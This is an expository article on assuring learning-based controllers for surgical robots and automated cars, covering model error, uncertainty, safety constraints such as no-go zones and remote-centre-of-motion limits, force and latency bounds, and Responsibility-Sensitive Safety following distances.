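# Assuring learning-based controllers in robotic surgery and autonomous driving when the system model is incomplete

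## Surgical robots, automated cars and the limits of their models

A surgical robot is a set of motorised arms that hold and move instruments inside a patient's body. Usually, a surgeon sits at a console, watches video from an endoscope (a thin camera inserted through a small cut) and moves two hand controls. The arms reproduce these movements without the tremor of the surgeon's hands. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in the robotic share of general surgery from 1.8% in 2012 to 15.1% in 2018. In an automated car, a computer does some or all of the driving.

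Surgical robots and automated cars act on things that equations cannot completely describe, such as living tissue, a wet road or a pedestrian who may or may not cross. Engineers increasingly fill the gap with learning-based controllers, which derive their commands, or their description of the world, from data as well as equations. This often works well, but it makes safety harder to show because traditional proofs start from the equations.

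Driverless taxis already carry passengers, but autonomous surgery is still almost entirely confined to the laboratory. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) identifies only three earlier studies in which a robot removed a three-dimensional tumour-like mass on its own.

### The control loop

A surgical robot and an automated car run the same cycle many times a second. Software uses sensor measurements to estimate the state, meaning the quantities that matter for what happens next, such as positions, speeds and forces. A controller then chooses a command, and motors or brakes carry it out. The rule that turns observations into commands is called the policy.

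An automated car approaches a crossing at 50 km/h. Its software uses data from cameras, radar and wheel sensors to estimate the car's speed and the position of a pedestrian, 30 metres ahead and one step from the kerb. The controller picks a deceleration, the brakes apply it, and a fraction of a second later the loop runs again with a shorter distance and a lower speed.

A robot that passes a needle through tissue uses different parts for the same functions. Sensors at the motors give the joint angles, and the endoscope shows the tip of the instrument. The software combines the two to work out where the tip is and which way it points, and the controller computes joint speeds that move the tip closer to the goal. The motors then pull on thin cables that turn the joints.

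Feedback of this kind can correct many errors. If the car slows less than the controller expected, the controller can measure the shortfall and brake harder. But feedback corrects only errors that the sensors detect, and only after they have happened, which is too late if the error has cut an artery or caused a collision. So the controller also needs a way to predict what a command will do.

### What the system model leaves out

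That prediction comes from the system model, a mathematical description of how the machine and its surroundings respond to a command. In its simplest form it reads: rate of change = known part + unknown part. In symbols,

dx/dt = f(x, u) + d(x, u, w)

where x is the state, u the command and w any outside disturbance. The function f holds what engineers can write down in advance, such as the geometry of an arm or the mass of a car. Everything else goes into d. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, use the same split, with the next state in place of the rate of change. Model error is the difference between what the system model predicts and what happens. If the model consists of f alone, the model error is all of d; if data supply an estimate of d, the error is whatever that estimate misses.

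In surgery, much of d comes from the tissue. Organs stretch, slide and bleed, and the camera may not show how they are attached to each other. *Intuition-guided Reinforcement Learning for Soft Tissue Manipulation with Unknown Constraints* points out that pulling and cutting can change these attachments, so the robot alters the system it is trying to predict. *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) expects autonomy to advance first in orthopaedics and neurosurgery, where the anatomy is rigid, and more gradually where tissue deforms and bleeds.

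The arm is a second source of error. The cables that drive it stretch, rub and lag behind the motors, so the joint angles that the software reads are often wrong. *Stable Tracking-in-the-Loop Control of Cable-Driven Surgical Manipulators* (Joglekar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research platform for surgical robotics. The first four joints of its arm lie outside the endoscope's view. Software can compare the visible tip with its expected position and apply one combined correction, but it usually cannot tell which hidden joint caused the discrepancy. The corrected model then has the tip in the right place but the rest of the arm in the wrong shape.

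How much reading errors matter depends on the controller. Joglekar and colleagues added these errors in steps in a simulation of the hidden joints alone. At the first step, the median final position error rose from 0.8 mm to 70.3 mm for a controller that relied on calibration, but only from 0.6 mm to 0.8 mm for their own, which used the camera. At the largest errors they tried, their controller failed too, with a median error of 72.1 mm. They also proved that their controller remains stable as long as the fourth joint's reading error is below 75 degrees; the typical real error is about 10 degrees. The proof assumes, among other things, that the reading errors change slowly.

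A third gap is force. Surgeons can feel how hard their hands are pulling, but surgical robots largely remove that cue, as *Haptic and Palpation Sensing for Robotic Surgery* explains. Sensors at the instrument tip would help, but Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues note in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* that an instrument must either survive sterilisation or be cheap enough to throw away, and sensors make both harder. Alternatively, a network can estimate the force from the robot's own motion and motor data, but it needs examples in which the true force is known, and these are hard to get. Peng, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Disturbance in the Force*, built a rig to provide them, in which six motors around the workspace pull on the instrument through cables while the robot moves. In preliminary tests, the errors in the applied force were less than 1 newton.

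Electric cutting tools burn tissue and fill the cavity with smoke, which can hide the instrument from the camera just as it cuts. The editorial *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* adds blocked views and changing light to the conditions that weaken systems developed on controlled datasets.

A car is better understood than a cable-driven arm, except for the grip of its tyres. Its shortest stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, g the acceleration of gravity and μ the friction coefficient. At 50 km/h, a car stops in about 12 metres on dry asphalt, where μ is around 0.8, but needs about 98 metres on ice, where μ is around 0.1. A car that could stop for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead on dry asphalt would therefore not stop in time on ice, yet the two roads may look much the same to a camera.

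In driving, the rest of the unknown part lies mostly outside the car. A child behind a parked van reflects no light or radar to the sensors, so the estimated state contains no child. The sensors can measure the positions of people in plain view but not their intentions. Brunke and colleagues list agents whose plans the robot does not know among the basic sources of uncertainty in robotics. People also react to the car, so a driver who sees it slow down may take the gap. The unknown part therefore depends on the command u, and no recording of past traffic shows what people would have done had the car acted differently.

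### Uncertainty that data can reduce, and variation that stays

More measurements would reduce some of this ignorance, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty, but not the rest, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. The stiffness of one patient's liver is a fixed property that the robot could learn by gentle probing. Sensor noise remains however long the robot measures. More data can improve the estimate of how often pedestrians at the kerb step out, but it cannot determine whether a particular pedestrian will.

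*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to distinguish uncertainty caused by missing data from measurement noise. A car crosses unknown terrain and takes noisy measurements of terrain height, except over one stretch where it takes none. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a predicted curve with a band of uncertainty around it, produces a wider band over that stretch. Measurements taken there would narrow the band, but each new reading would be just as noisy as the earlier ones.

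A stated uncertainty is only as reliable as the assumptions that produced it. In the same example, when Schoellig and colleagues gave the statistical models an unsuitable assumption about the shape of the terrain, the predicted curve could be wrong and the uncertainty band too narrow.

Whether uncertainty counts as chance or as something more data could reduce also depends on the sensors. Loss of grip seems much less random if a car can detect water on the road. Even when data could reduce the uncertainty, enough may not be available in time. A surgical robot first encounters each patient's tissue during the operation, whereas a fleet of cars can drive the same junction thousands of times. The safety margin has to cover the remaining uncertainty of both kinds.

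### Three places where learning enters

Learning can supply part of the system model. Engineers keep the equations they trust, record how the real machine departs from them, and fit a function to the difference. *Efficiently Calibrating Cable-Driven Surgical Robots with RGBD Fiducial Sensing* (2020) used this method to correct cable errors. A depth camera tracked printed markers on the arm, collecting 1,800 samples in 31 minutes, and a neural network trained on them in under a minute. The mean tracking error fell from 2.96 mm to 0.65 mm, and the success rate rose from 39.4% to 96.7% on a standard training exercise for surgeons that involves moving small pegs. But cables keep stretching, so such calibrations degrade, as Joglekar and colleagues observe.

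A controller can also learn its policy directly by imitating experts. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, engineers pair observations with the expert's commands and train a network to give the same command for the same observation. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, trained such a policy for the clipping and cutting steps of a gallbladder removal. Its upper level gives instructions in words, for example to move the left gripper closer, and its lower level turns them into instrument motion.

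A known weakness of imitation is that small errors lead the robot into situations that no expert demonstrated. These situations are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, so the network's output may be poor. Kim and colleagues therefore included recovery examples, in which the person collecting data deliberately put the robot into a failed state, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the training set contained about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. The policy then completed the procedure without human intervention on all eight gallbladders that were new to it. However, the organs were outside the body and had no circulation, and eight successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of 30%.

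The third route is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Engineers define a reward r for each state and command, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total, E[Σ γᵏ r(xₖ, uₖ)], where k counts time steps and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. This requires no expert, and the policy may find solutions that no expert would show. But the algorithm has to try bad commands to learn that they are bad, so trials usually take place in a simulator, whose own model error passes into the policy. The overview by Schoellig and colleagues lists the guarantees of reinforcement learning without a system model as "none intrinsic", so any guarantee has to come from something added to it.

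### How far these methods have reached

The 2026 review by Schoellig and colleagues marks ten years of special sessions on learning-based control at one large conference, with 182 papers. It highlights applications including autonomous driving and racing, drones, robot manipulation, power electronics and industrial processes. It highlights no surgical robots, and its healthcare example is the gradual reduction of medication.

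Hardware applications are scarce even where the theory is strong. One active line of work trains a fast network to copy a slow controller that re-solves a planning problem at every step. The review reports only a few hardware applications of this approach, one of them on production-grade control units for cars. It still lists learning during operation without losing guarantees as an open problem, along with creating benchmarks that reflect the needs of deployment.

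The sample is narrow because it comes from academics who want proofs, and companies that run automated cars publish little of their control software. The proofs also tend to leave out state estimation, the hardest step for a surgical robot. Brunke and colleagues assume direct, if noisy, measurements of the state, and Schoellig and colleagues mostly do the same. When there is smoke on the lens and four joints are out of view, estimating the state is a large part of the problem.

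### Who supervises

How much a model error matters depends partly on whether a person is watching. For cars, the common scale of driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. In that scale, the operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. The minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that the car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. According to Attanasio and colleagues, a 2017 editorial in *Science Robotics* adapted the driving levels for surgical robots.

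| Level | What the car does | Who supervises the car | What the surgical robot does | Who supervises the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | Driver, who does all the driving | Copies the surgeon's movements | Surgeon, who controls every movement |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver, who does the rest | Guides or restrains the surgeon's movements | Surgeon, who stays in control throughout |
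| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver, who must watch the road | Carries out a task that the surgeon has specified | Surgeon, who hands over control for that task |
| 3 | Drives within its operational design domain | The system; the driver may look away but must take over on request | Plans a task and updates the plan while carrying it out | Surgeon, who approves the plan and watches |
| 4 | Same, and reaches a minimal risk condition unaided | The system; no driver has to be ready | Plans and carries out a sequence of tasks | Surgeon, who oversees the procedure |
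| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | The system | Performs the whole operation | Nobody |

Matching level numbers for cars and surgical robots are misleading because the two scales measure different things. The driving scale is based on who watches the road and who steps in when something goes wrong, while the surgical scale is based mainly on who makes the plan. At Level 3, a driver may stop watching the road, but a surgeon still has to watch the robot.

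Reviewers disagree about how autonomous existing robots are. Attanasio and colleagues put the da Vinci, which copies the surgeon's hands, at Level 0. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) put such systems at Level 1, the lowest level on their scale. They put a robot that mills bone to a plan at Level 3, the highest level they found among robots cleared for sale in the United States, while *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling at Level 4. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a finer scheme, from an international technical report, based on how far the machine performs each of four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. This seems more useful for safety than a single number, since it shows where a person could still catch a mistake. Lee and colleagues caution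 that levels of autonomy do not fully classify risk, which depends on the procedure.

### Assurance, certification and the safety case

Assurance means building justified confidence that a system will be safe in a stated use. It draws on design rules, proofs, tests and monitoring, and continues after the product enters service.

Certification is a formal decision that allows a product's use. Its legal name and content vary. For example, a surgical robot may need device clearance, a car may need type approval, and a driverless taxi service may need a permit.

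A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones, for example that a car can stop for a pedestrian on a wet road at a given speed, and supports each with a proof, a test result or an operating record.

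## Safety requirements written as limits on motion

A controller can act on a safety requirement only if its software can check the requirement against the estimated state many times a second. Software cannot check "do not injure the artery" directly, so engineers choose a quantity that it can calculate and that changes before the harm happens, then set a limit on it and add a margin for error. For the artery, the quantity is the distance between the instrument and the vessel wall, the limit is zero and the margin might be 2 mm. The result is a safety constraint, a condition on position, force, speed or distance that must hold throughout operation. It is usually written as h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a function that is zero or positive while the state x is acceptable.

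An instrument can meet this constraint and still be about to break it. Suppose it is 3 mm from the artery and moving straight towards it at 100 mm/s. If the motors can slow it by at most 1,000 mm/s², it needs 5 mm to stop, so it would reach the artery even if it started braking immediately. The controller therefore has to keep the instrument inside a smaller region, the safe set, which contains only states that meet the constraints and from which some available command can keep meeting them.

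### No-go zones around vessels, nerves and tumours

The simplest no-go zone is a sphere. With centre c and radius r, and with x now standing for the position of the instrument tip,

h(x) = ‖x − c‖² − r²

Vessels and nerves are long and thin, so a cylinder fits them better. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, build one from two conditions:

h_side(x) = ‖(x − c) × v‖ − r

h_end(x) = |(x − c) · v| − l/2

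Here c is the middle of the cylinder, v is a unit vector along its axis, and l is its length. The tip is outside the cylinder if either value is positive, so h is the larger of the two. For an artery with a radius of 3 mm and a margin of 2 mm, r is 5 mm, and a tip 6 mm from the axis can move 1 mm closer before it reaches the cylinder.

Learned policies do not avoid no-go zones by themselves. When Hu and colleagues added such zones to simulated surgical exercises, policies without the constraint often entered them, in up to 100% of trials in tight tasks such as picking up a needle. A hospital can therefore learn little from a high task success rate about what else the instrument touched.

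A zone can also protect a tumour that the surgeon wants to remove. Early tumours in the lining of the digestive tract should come out in one undamaged piece so that a pathologist can examine them. *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation* (Kim, Iturrate and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires ‖x − Pₙ‖ ≥ rₙ for the centre Pₙ of every tumour, with a cutting margin rₙ that depends on the tumour's size. The robot has to satisfy all these conditions at once. Where two spheres overlap, the permitted region has a sharp corner, which causes problems for methods that need derivatives. The paper proposes a smooth border slightly inside the permitted region, which gives up a little usable space.

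All of these formulas concern the tip, but the rest of the instrument can also do harm. In operations through the nose, surgeons use instruments 100 to 300 mm long and 3 to 4 mm thick and see only the area near the tips, so the shafts can hit tissue or each other out of sight. *Dynamic Active Constraints for Surgical Robots using Vector Field Inequalities* (Marinho, Adorno and colleagues, 2018) treats each shaft as a line and limits its distance from points and other lines.

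### The pivot at the incision

In keyhole surgery, each instrument enters the body through a port, a short tube in the body wall. The instrument may slide in and out, roll about its own axis and tilt, but its shaft must always pass through the same point, the remote centre of motion. Otherwise it levers against the body wall and can bruise or tear it. As a formula, this is an equality:

d = ‖(p − e) × s‖ = 0

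where p is the pivot, e any point on the shaft and s a unit vector along the shaft. *Safe Path following for Middle Ear Surgery* (2023) distinguishes this tight fit from an opening wider than the tool. There, the tool has some freedom to move sideways, and d only has to stay below the width of the gap.

Some robots keep the pivot mechanically. The da Vinci, for example, has a parallelogram linkage that can only turn about one point. Software can do the same job on an ordinary industrial arm. Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery*, calculate the arm's motion directly from the tip velocity v that the surgeon or policy wants. If r is the vector from the pivot to the tip, the instrument must turn at the rate

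ω = (r × v) / ‖r‖²

and slide along its shaft by whatever part of v points in that direction. A tip 100 mm beyond the pivot that should move sideways at 10 mm/s requires a turning rate of 0.1 radians per second. If the arm holds the instrument 200 mm outside the pivot, it has to move that end at 20 mm/s in the opposite direction. With the tip only 10 mm beyond the pivot, the same tip speed would require 200 mm/s from the arm, so a harmless-looking command can become a violent one near the body wall.

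Rodriguez and colleagues calculated the shaft's distance from the pivot about 500 times a second in tests on artificial tissue, animal organs outside the body and live pigs. The distance stayed below 1 mm throughout. But they calculated it from the arm's joint readings and the commanded pivot, so the result is good evidence that the arm kept the shaft close to the commanded pivot, and much weaker evidence that this pivot matched the real incision.

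Heartbeat, breathing and repositioning of the patient can all shift the incision away from the pivot that the robot has stored, as Nasiri and Wang (2024) point out in *Admittance Control for Adaptive Remote Center of Motion in Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery*. Mechanical pivots have the same problem, and staff also align them by hand, using marks on the port. Yang, Al-Zogbi and colleagues (2025), in *Sensorless Remote Center of Motion Misalignment Estimation*, measured the effects of misalignment on artificial tissue. They treat the tissue as a spring, which makes the sideways force about kD sin θ, where k is the stiffness, D the offset along the shaft and θ the tilt. With an offset of 20 mm and a tilt of 30 degrees, the shaft pushes the incision 10 mm to the side. In their tests, offsets above 20 mm could produce forces large enough to damage tissue. Their software could estimate offsets of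 that size to within 5 mm from the motor torques, without an extra sensor.

According to *Teleoperation of Continuum Instruments* (2024), when the port moves, the shaft's velocity at the port, measured at right angles to the shaft, has to match the port's velocity. Noisy measurements make an exact match impossible, so a practical controller needs a tolerance. The method of Marinho and colleagues can provide one by letting the shaft stray up to a small set distance from the pivot.

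### Force, speed and delay

A force limit, ‖F‖ ≤ F_max, is simple to write, but F_max is hard to choose because the forces used differ between types of surgery. *Tool-tissue forces in surgery* (Golahmadi, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 45 studies of the forces between instruments and tissue. The averages ranged from 0.04 newtons in eye surgery and 0.68 newtons in brain surgery to 4.67 newtons in general surgery and 9.79 newtons in urology. Force also varies with the manoeuvre, even within one organ. *Forces exerted during microneurosurgery* (Marcus, Zareinia and colleagues, 2014) found that separating a brain membrane in cadavers took 0.22 newtons with a blunt technique and 0.03 newtons with a sharp one.

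These are forces that surgeons used, not the force at which tissue tears. *Surgeons' Perceptions on the Utility of a Conceptual Novel Force Sensor* states that researchers still need to determine safe force ranges for particular manoeuvres. A robot that holds an organ aside needs a lower force limit as well as an upper one, because too little force prevents the surgeon from completing the task.

Newer robots can at least measure force routinely. The da Vinci 5 has instruments with force feedback, and *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* reports median tip forces of about 1.4 to 1.7 newtons across types of chest operation. The median was 1.79 newtons with the feedback off and fell with each increase in sensitivity. Measurement error limits how useful a force constraint can be. An error of just under 1 newton, which is within the range of Peng and colleagues' test rig, would be tolerable in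 urology but exceeds the average force in brain surgery.

Speed limits also depend on the robot and the task, and engineers often let the user set them. On the platform of Rodriguez and colleagues, the user sets limits on acceleration and on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The software plans each movement as a smooth curve lasting 0.5 seconds and extends the duration if the movement would exceed a limit. A 10 mm movement from rest to rest would peak at 37.5 mm/s and 231 mm/s² in that time. With an acceleration limit of 100 mm/s², it would have to last at least 0.76 seconds.

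Latency, the delay between a measurement and the response to it, turns speed into distance. An instrument moving at speed v travels a distance vτ during a delay of τ seconds, and another v²/(2a) while it slows at rate a. Its distance d from a no-go zone must therefore satisfy

d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

At 50 mm/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 500 mm/s², the instrument needs 7.5 mm to stop. With only 4 mm of clearance, the same formula limits the delay τ to 0.03 seconds. If the delay can't be that short, the instrument has to move more slowly.

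### Keeping instruments in view

A surgeon who supervises a robot can stop a mistake only if the camera shows it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *VisionSafeEnhanced VPC*, automate the arm that holds the endoscope and require the instrument to stay within a circle on the image:

h(s) = r² − ‖s − s_c‖²

where s is the instrument's position in the image, s_c the centre of the view and r the radius of the circle, all in pixels. Because cable friction and noise make the next position uncertain, they also limit the probability of leaving the circle. If s̄ is the predicted position and σ its standard deviation, the condition is

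‖s̄ − s_c‖ + κσ ≤ r

The number κ comes from the normal distribution and grows with the required probability. For a circle with a radius of 400 pixels and a σ of 20 pixels, a requirement of 99% (κ ≈ 2.33) keeps the predicted position within 353 pixels of the centre, and 99.9% (κ ≈ 3.09) keeps it within 338. The conversion treats the edge of the circle as a straight line, which is nearly right when σ is small compared with the radius r but otherwise overestimates the probability of staying inside the circle.

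In experiments on a commercial surgical robot, Wang and colleagues kept the target in view more than 99.9% of the time. Their formula covers only the instrument's position in the image, so a centered instrument would satisfy it even if smoke filled the frame.

### Virtual fixtures, and why moving tissue defeats a fixed zone

Software limits on a surgeon's movements predate learned policies. A virtual fixture, or active constraint, is a boundary or path that exists only in the robot's software and changes how the instrument follows the surgeon's hand. A guidance fixture steers the instrument along a useful path, much as a ruler guides a pencil. A forbidden-region fixture stops the instrument at the edge of a no-go zone, even if the surgeon keeps pushing.

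*Virtual Fixture Assistance for Suturing in Robot-Aided Pediatric Endoscopic Surgery* (2019) describes a guidance fixture for looping thread around an instrument, a step in tying a knot. The software attaches an invisible cylinder to one instrument and keeps the other within a region around it, which cuts out unnecessary movement. *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) generates the boundary of a forbidden region from a surface model of the patient's anatomy, so the boundary can follow the shape of an organ more closely than a sphere or cylinder would.

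In many systems, an optimiser enforces the fixture. At every cycle it looks for the joint speeds that follow the surgeon's command as closely as possible without breaking a limit. Earlier versions often switched the limit on only at the boundary, which could jerk the instrument, and some attempts to smooth this out also slowed harmless movement along the boundary. Marinho and colleagues limit the speed of approach instead:

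rate of change of d ≥ −ηd

where d is the distance to the zone and η a constant. With η at 2 per second, the tip may approach at 20 mm/s from 10 mm away, at 2 mm/s from 1 mm away and not at all at the boundary. Movement along the boundary stays free.

In their work on tumour removal, Kim and colleagues recommend replacing virtual fixtures with control barrier functions, arguing that virtual fixtures tend to be discontinuous and lack formal guarantees. This criticism is fair for older virtual fixtures, but the inequality of Marinho and colleagues is smooth and has the same form as the condition behind control barrier functions. If the controller obeys it and the measured distance is correct, d can shrink towards zero but never cross it.

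The measured distance is correct only if the software knows where the tissue is. The distance changes for two reasons:

rate of change of d = effect of the robot's motion + ζ

where ζ is the effect of the zone's own motion. Fixing a zone before the operation amounts to setting ζ to zero. Suppose that breathing shifts a vessel by 6 mm, and the tip stands still 5 mm from where the scan showed the vessel wall. The vessel moves into the instrument while the calculated distance remains 5 mm. When the vessel moves the other way, the zone blocks the surgeon from tissue that is safe to cut. Widening the zone by 6 mm would cover the movement, but then a tumour 4 mm from the vessel would lie inside the zone and the robot could not reach it.

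With ζ in the formula, the controller can move the tip out of the vessel's way. If the vessel approaches at 4 mm/s and η is 2 per second, the tip has to back off as soon as the distance falls below 2 mm. Marinho and colleagues assume that the controller knows ζ from tracking or estimation. This is reasonable for a second robotic instrument, because the software can calculate its position. It is a much stronger assumption for a liver, which changes shape, can be obscured by smoke, and hangs differently after each cut.

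### A safe following distance for cars

On the road, the requirement "never be in a collision" can't serve as a constraint. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has neighbours on all sides, and if they close in, no command will save it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a weaker requirement, that the car should never cause a collision. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and called their approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas, starting from five everyday rules:

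- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if that is possible without causing another.

The first rule leads to the best-known formula. A rear car travelling at speed v_r follows a front car travelling at v_f in the same lane. In the reasonable worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at rate b_max. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_min, the minimum rate it can reliably achieve.

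During the response time, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. Braking to a stop from there takes another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min). The front car, meanwhile, travels v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops. The gap between them has to cover the difference:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero, if this comes out negative.

The formula compares only the cars' final positions, so it doesn't by itself rule out an earlier collision. The gap can only grow until the front car becomes the slower of the two. Because RSS assumes that b_max is larger than b_min, the front car then stays slower until it stops, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The smallest gap is therefore either the first or the last, and if both are positive, the cars don't collide. Without the braking assumption, the cars could collide while both were still moving, and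 the formula would not rule this out.

In an example with two cars travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, so it can reach 21.5 m/s before it brakes.

| Distance in metres | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more | Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, during the response | 10.4 | 10.4 |
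| Rear car, while braking | 57.8 | 77.0 |
| Front car, while braking | −25.0 | −25.0 |
| Required gap | 43.2 | 62.4 |

Losing a quarter of the assured braking, perhaps to a wet road or worn tyres, lengthens the required gap by almost half.

The formula comes with a rule called the proper response. If the gap falls below d_min, the car has ρ seconds in which its acceleration must not exceed a, and it must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that this pairing is useful because it reduces a claim about the future to a condition that software can check now. The states with a large enough gap form a safe set, and braking keeps the car in it. Hasuo noted that the proofs at the time were ordinary mathematics, open to human error. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) then used a theorem prover, a program that checks every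 step of a proof, to prove the absence of collisions for driving in one direction.

The same reasoning applies to other situations, with different worst cases. Two cars driving towards each other at 20 m/s each need about 136 metres between them, given the parameters above and 4 m/s² of braking for both. Cars side by side need a lateral gap, and a situation counts as dangerous only if the lateral and lengthwise distances are both too short. Each pair of vehicles produces its own limit on the car's acceleration, and the car follows the strictest one, so a crowded road does not require a joint calculation for all the vehicles on it.

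### Pedestrians, traffic law and hand signals

For a pedestrian in plain view, RSS uses the same formula with smaller numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a person standing in a residential street has a response time of 0.5 seconds and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s². The person could then move half a metre in any direction before stopping, and a car must be able to stop outside that circle. For someone running at 10 km/h, the same values give about 5 metres, although the paper states roughly 15.

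What a car must do also depends on who has priority. In a residential street the pedestrian has priority, so cars have to be ready to yield. On a fast road with a pavement, a car doesn't have to allow for people stepping off the pavement. With the parameters of the worked example, the car approaching a crossing at 50 km/h, with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, needs about 37 metres to stop. If the pedestrian has priority, the car should already have slowed down. If the pedestrian has a red light and steps out anyway, the car must still brake, but under RSS it isn't responsible for the collision.

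Hidden people are harder to account for, because if any blind spot might contain someone moving at any speed, a car could never pass a parked van. RSS therefore caps the speed that a driver has to expect from a hidden person or vehicle, and the cap determines how cautiously the car must drive. A strict version would require the car to be able to stop before any point where a child could appear. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², a blind spot 10 metres ahead would then limit the car to about 26 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a more lenient version, in which the car need not allow for a hidden pedestrian jumping into its path.

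Some traffic laws are easy to write as limits on motion. A speed limit is v ≤ v_max, and a red light is a line that the front bumper must not cross. But rules have exceptions, and the exceptions interact. In RSS, a green light gives a car priority over other routes but not permission to go, so the car must wait if another is stuck in the junction. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes that the original RSS rules include equations but lack a logical form from which one could derive consequences. It restates them as obligations and permissions, such as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving together with permission to drive assertively, but does not cover general traffic law.

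A police officer's hand signal is an extreme case. The software has to decide whether the person in the road is an officer, whether the gesture means "stop" or "come through", and whether it is meant for this car or the one behind. A formula over positions and speeds cannot answer these questions, although once the software determines that the car must stop, the limit on its motion is an ordinary stop line. The signal may also require the car to drive through a red light or cross a solid line, so the software needs an order of precedence among its constraints. Similarly, a surgeon removing a gallbladder must be sure which duct is which before clipping one. A controller could respect every distance and force limit and still clip the wrong duct.

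### Criticisms of RSS, and the replies

The most basic objection is that the theorem depends on numbers the rear car can't know. It can't measure how hard the front car is able to brake, and if the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof no longer applies. The rear car's own braking is also uncertain, because grip depends on the road surface. In the worked example, a car that counts on braking at 4 m/s² but achieves only 3 m/s² leaves a gap 19 metres too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They want regulators to set the values and suggest different ones for wet or icy roads. This would make the assumptions public and consistent, which is better than burying them in code, but the car would still have to determine which surface it is on.

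Choosing cautious values for every parameter can make the required gap impractically long. With an unlimited b_max, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example grows from 43 to 68 metres. Even moderate values may be too cautious for dense traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a gap of 45 metres at 30 m/s as overly defensive, because drivers on motorways commonly keep less. At that speed, the parameters of the worked example require about 83 metres, and values that Hasuo quotes from a study of real driving still require about 70. Other drivers will move into a gap of that size, and the car will then have to brake again. Hasuo replies that the rules can become more permissive without losing their proofs, for example by counting swerving as well as braking as a way to avoid a collision, or by adapting to local driving habits. Much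 of this is presented as future work.

RSS also takes the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given. If the sensors overestimate the front car's speed by 1 m/s in the example, the calculated gap is 2.6 metres too short. Engineers can add a margin for such errors, and Hasuo cites work on rules that tolerate them. A margin does not help if the software fails to detect the pedestrian at all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object, so that an object would be missed only if they all failed together. This works to the extent that the failures are independent, but heavy rain or low sun may affect several sensors at once.

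Coverage is another problem, because engineers have to write and prove rules for each scenario, and there are a huge number of them. Hasuo acknowledges this but argues that an incomplete set of rules is still useful, because a car can follow the proven rules where they apply and rely on its ordinary controller elsewhere, and the proof of each rule remains valid as new ones are added.

Another concern is that RSS targets responsibility for collisions rather than collisions themselves. There would be no collisions if all road users followed the rules, but people do not, and a car that follows RSS perfectly can still crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that follows another at the correct distance. The car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the follower, with traffic beside it, hits that vehicle. They say it isn't clear that anyone was responsible.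 This gap matters more for safety than for assigning liability, because a fleet could break no rule and still injure people at a rate the public would not accept. RSS compliance is therefore better treated as a minimum requirement than as a definition of safe driving.

### Hard limits, limits on probability and limits on average cost

Engineers can ask for a constraint to hold in three different senses. A hard limit must hold at every time step k, for every disturbance within a stated range:

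h(xₖ) ≥ 0 for all k

A limit on probability, or chance constraint, accepts a small risk δ:

Pr[h(xₖ) ≥ 0] ≥ 1 − δ

A limit on average cost restricts an expected total:

E[Σ γᵏ c(xₖ, uₖ)] ≤ C

where c is a cost for each state and command, for example 1 whenever the instrument is out of view, and C is the budget. The form is the same as for the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes such limits convenient in training.

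Hard limits are the most reassuring, but they hold only while conditions stay within the stated range. RSS excludes collisions only as long as nobody brakes harder than b_max. If the disturbance has no upper bound, as with normally distributed noise, a hard limit may be impossible to guarantee, and the engineer has to cut off the tail somewhere. Safety then still depends on the probability that real conditions fall outside the range.

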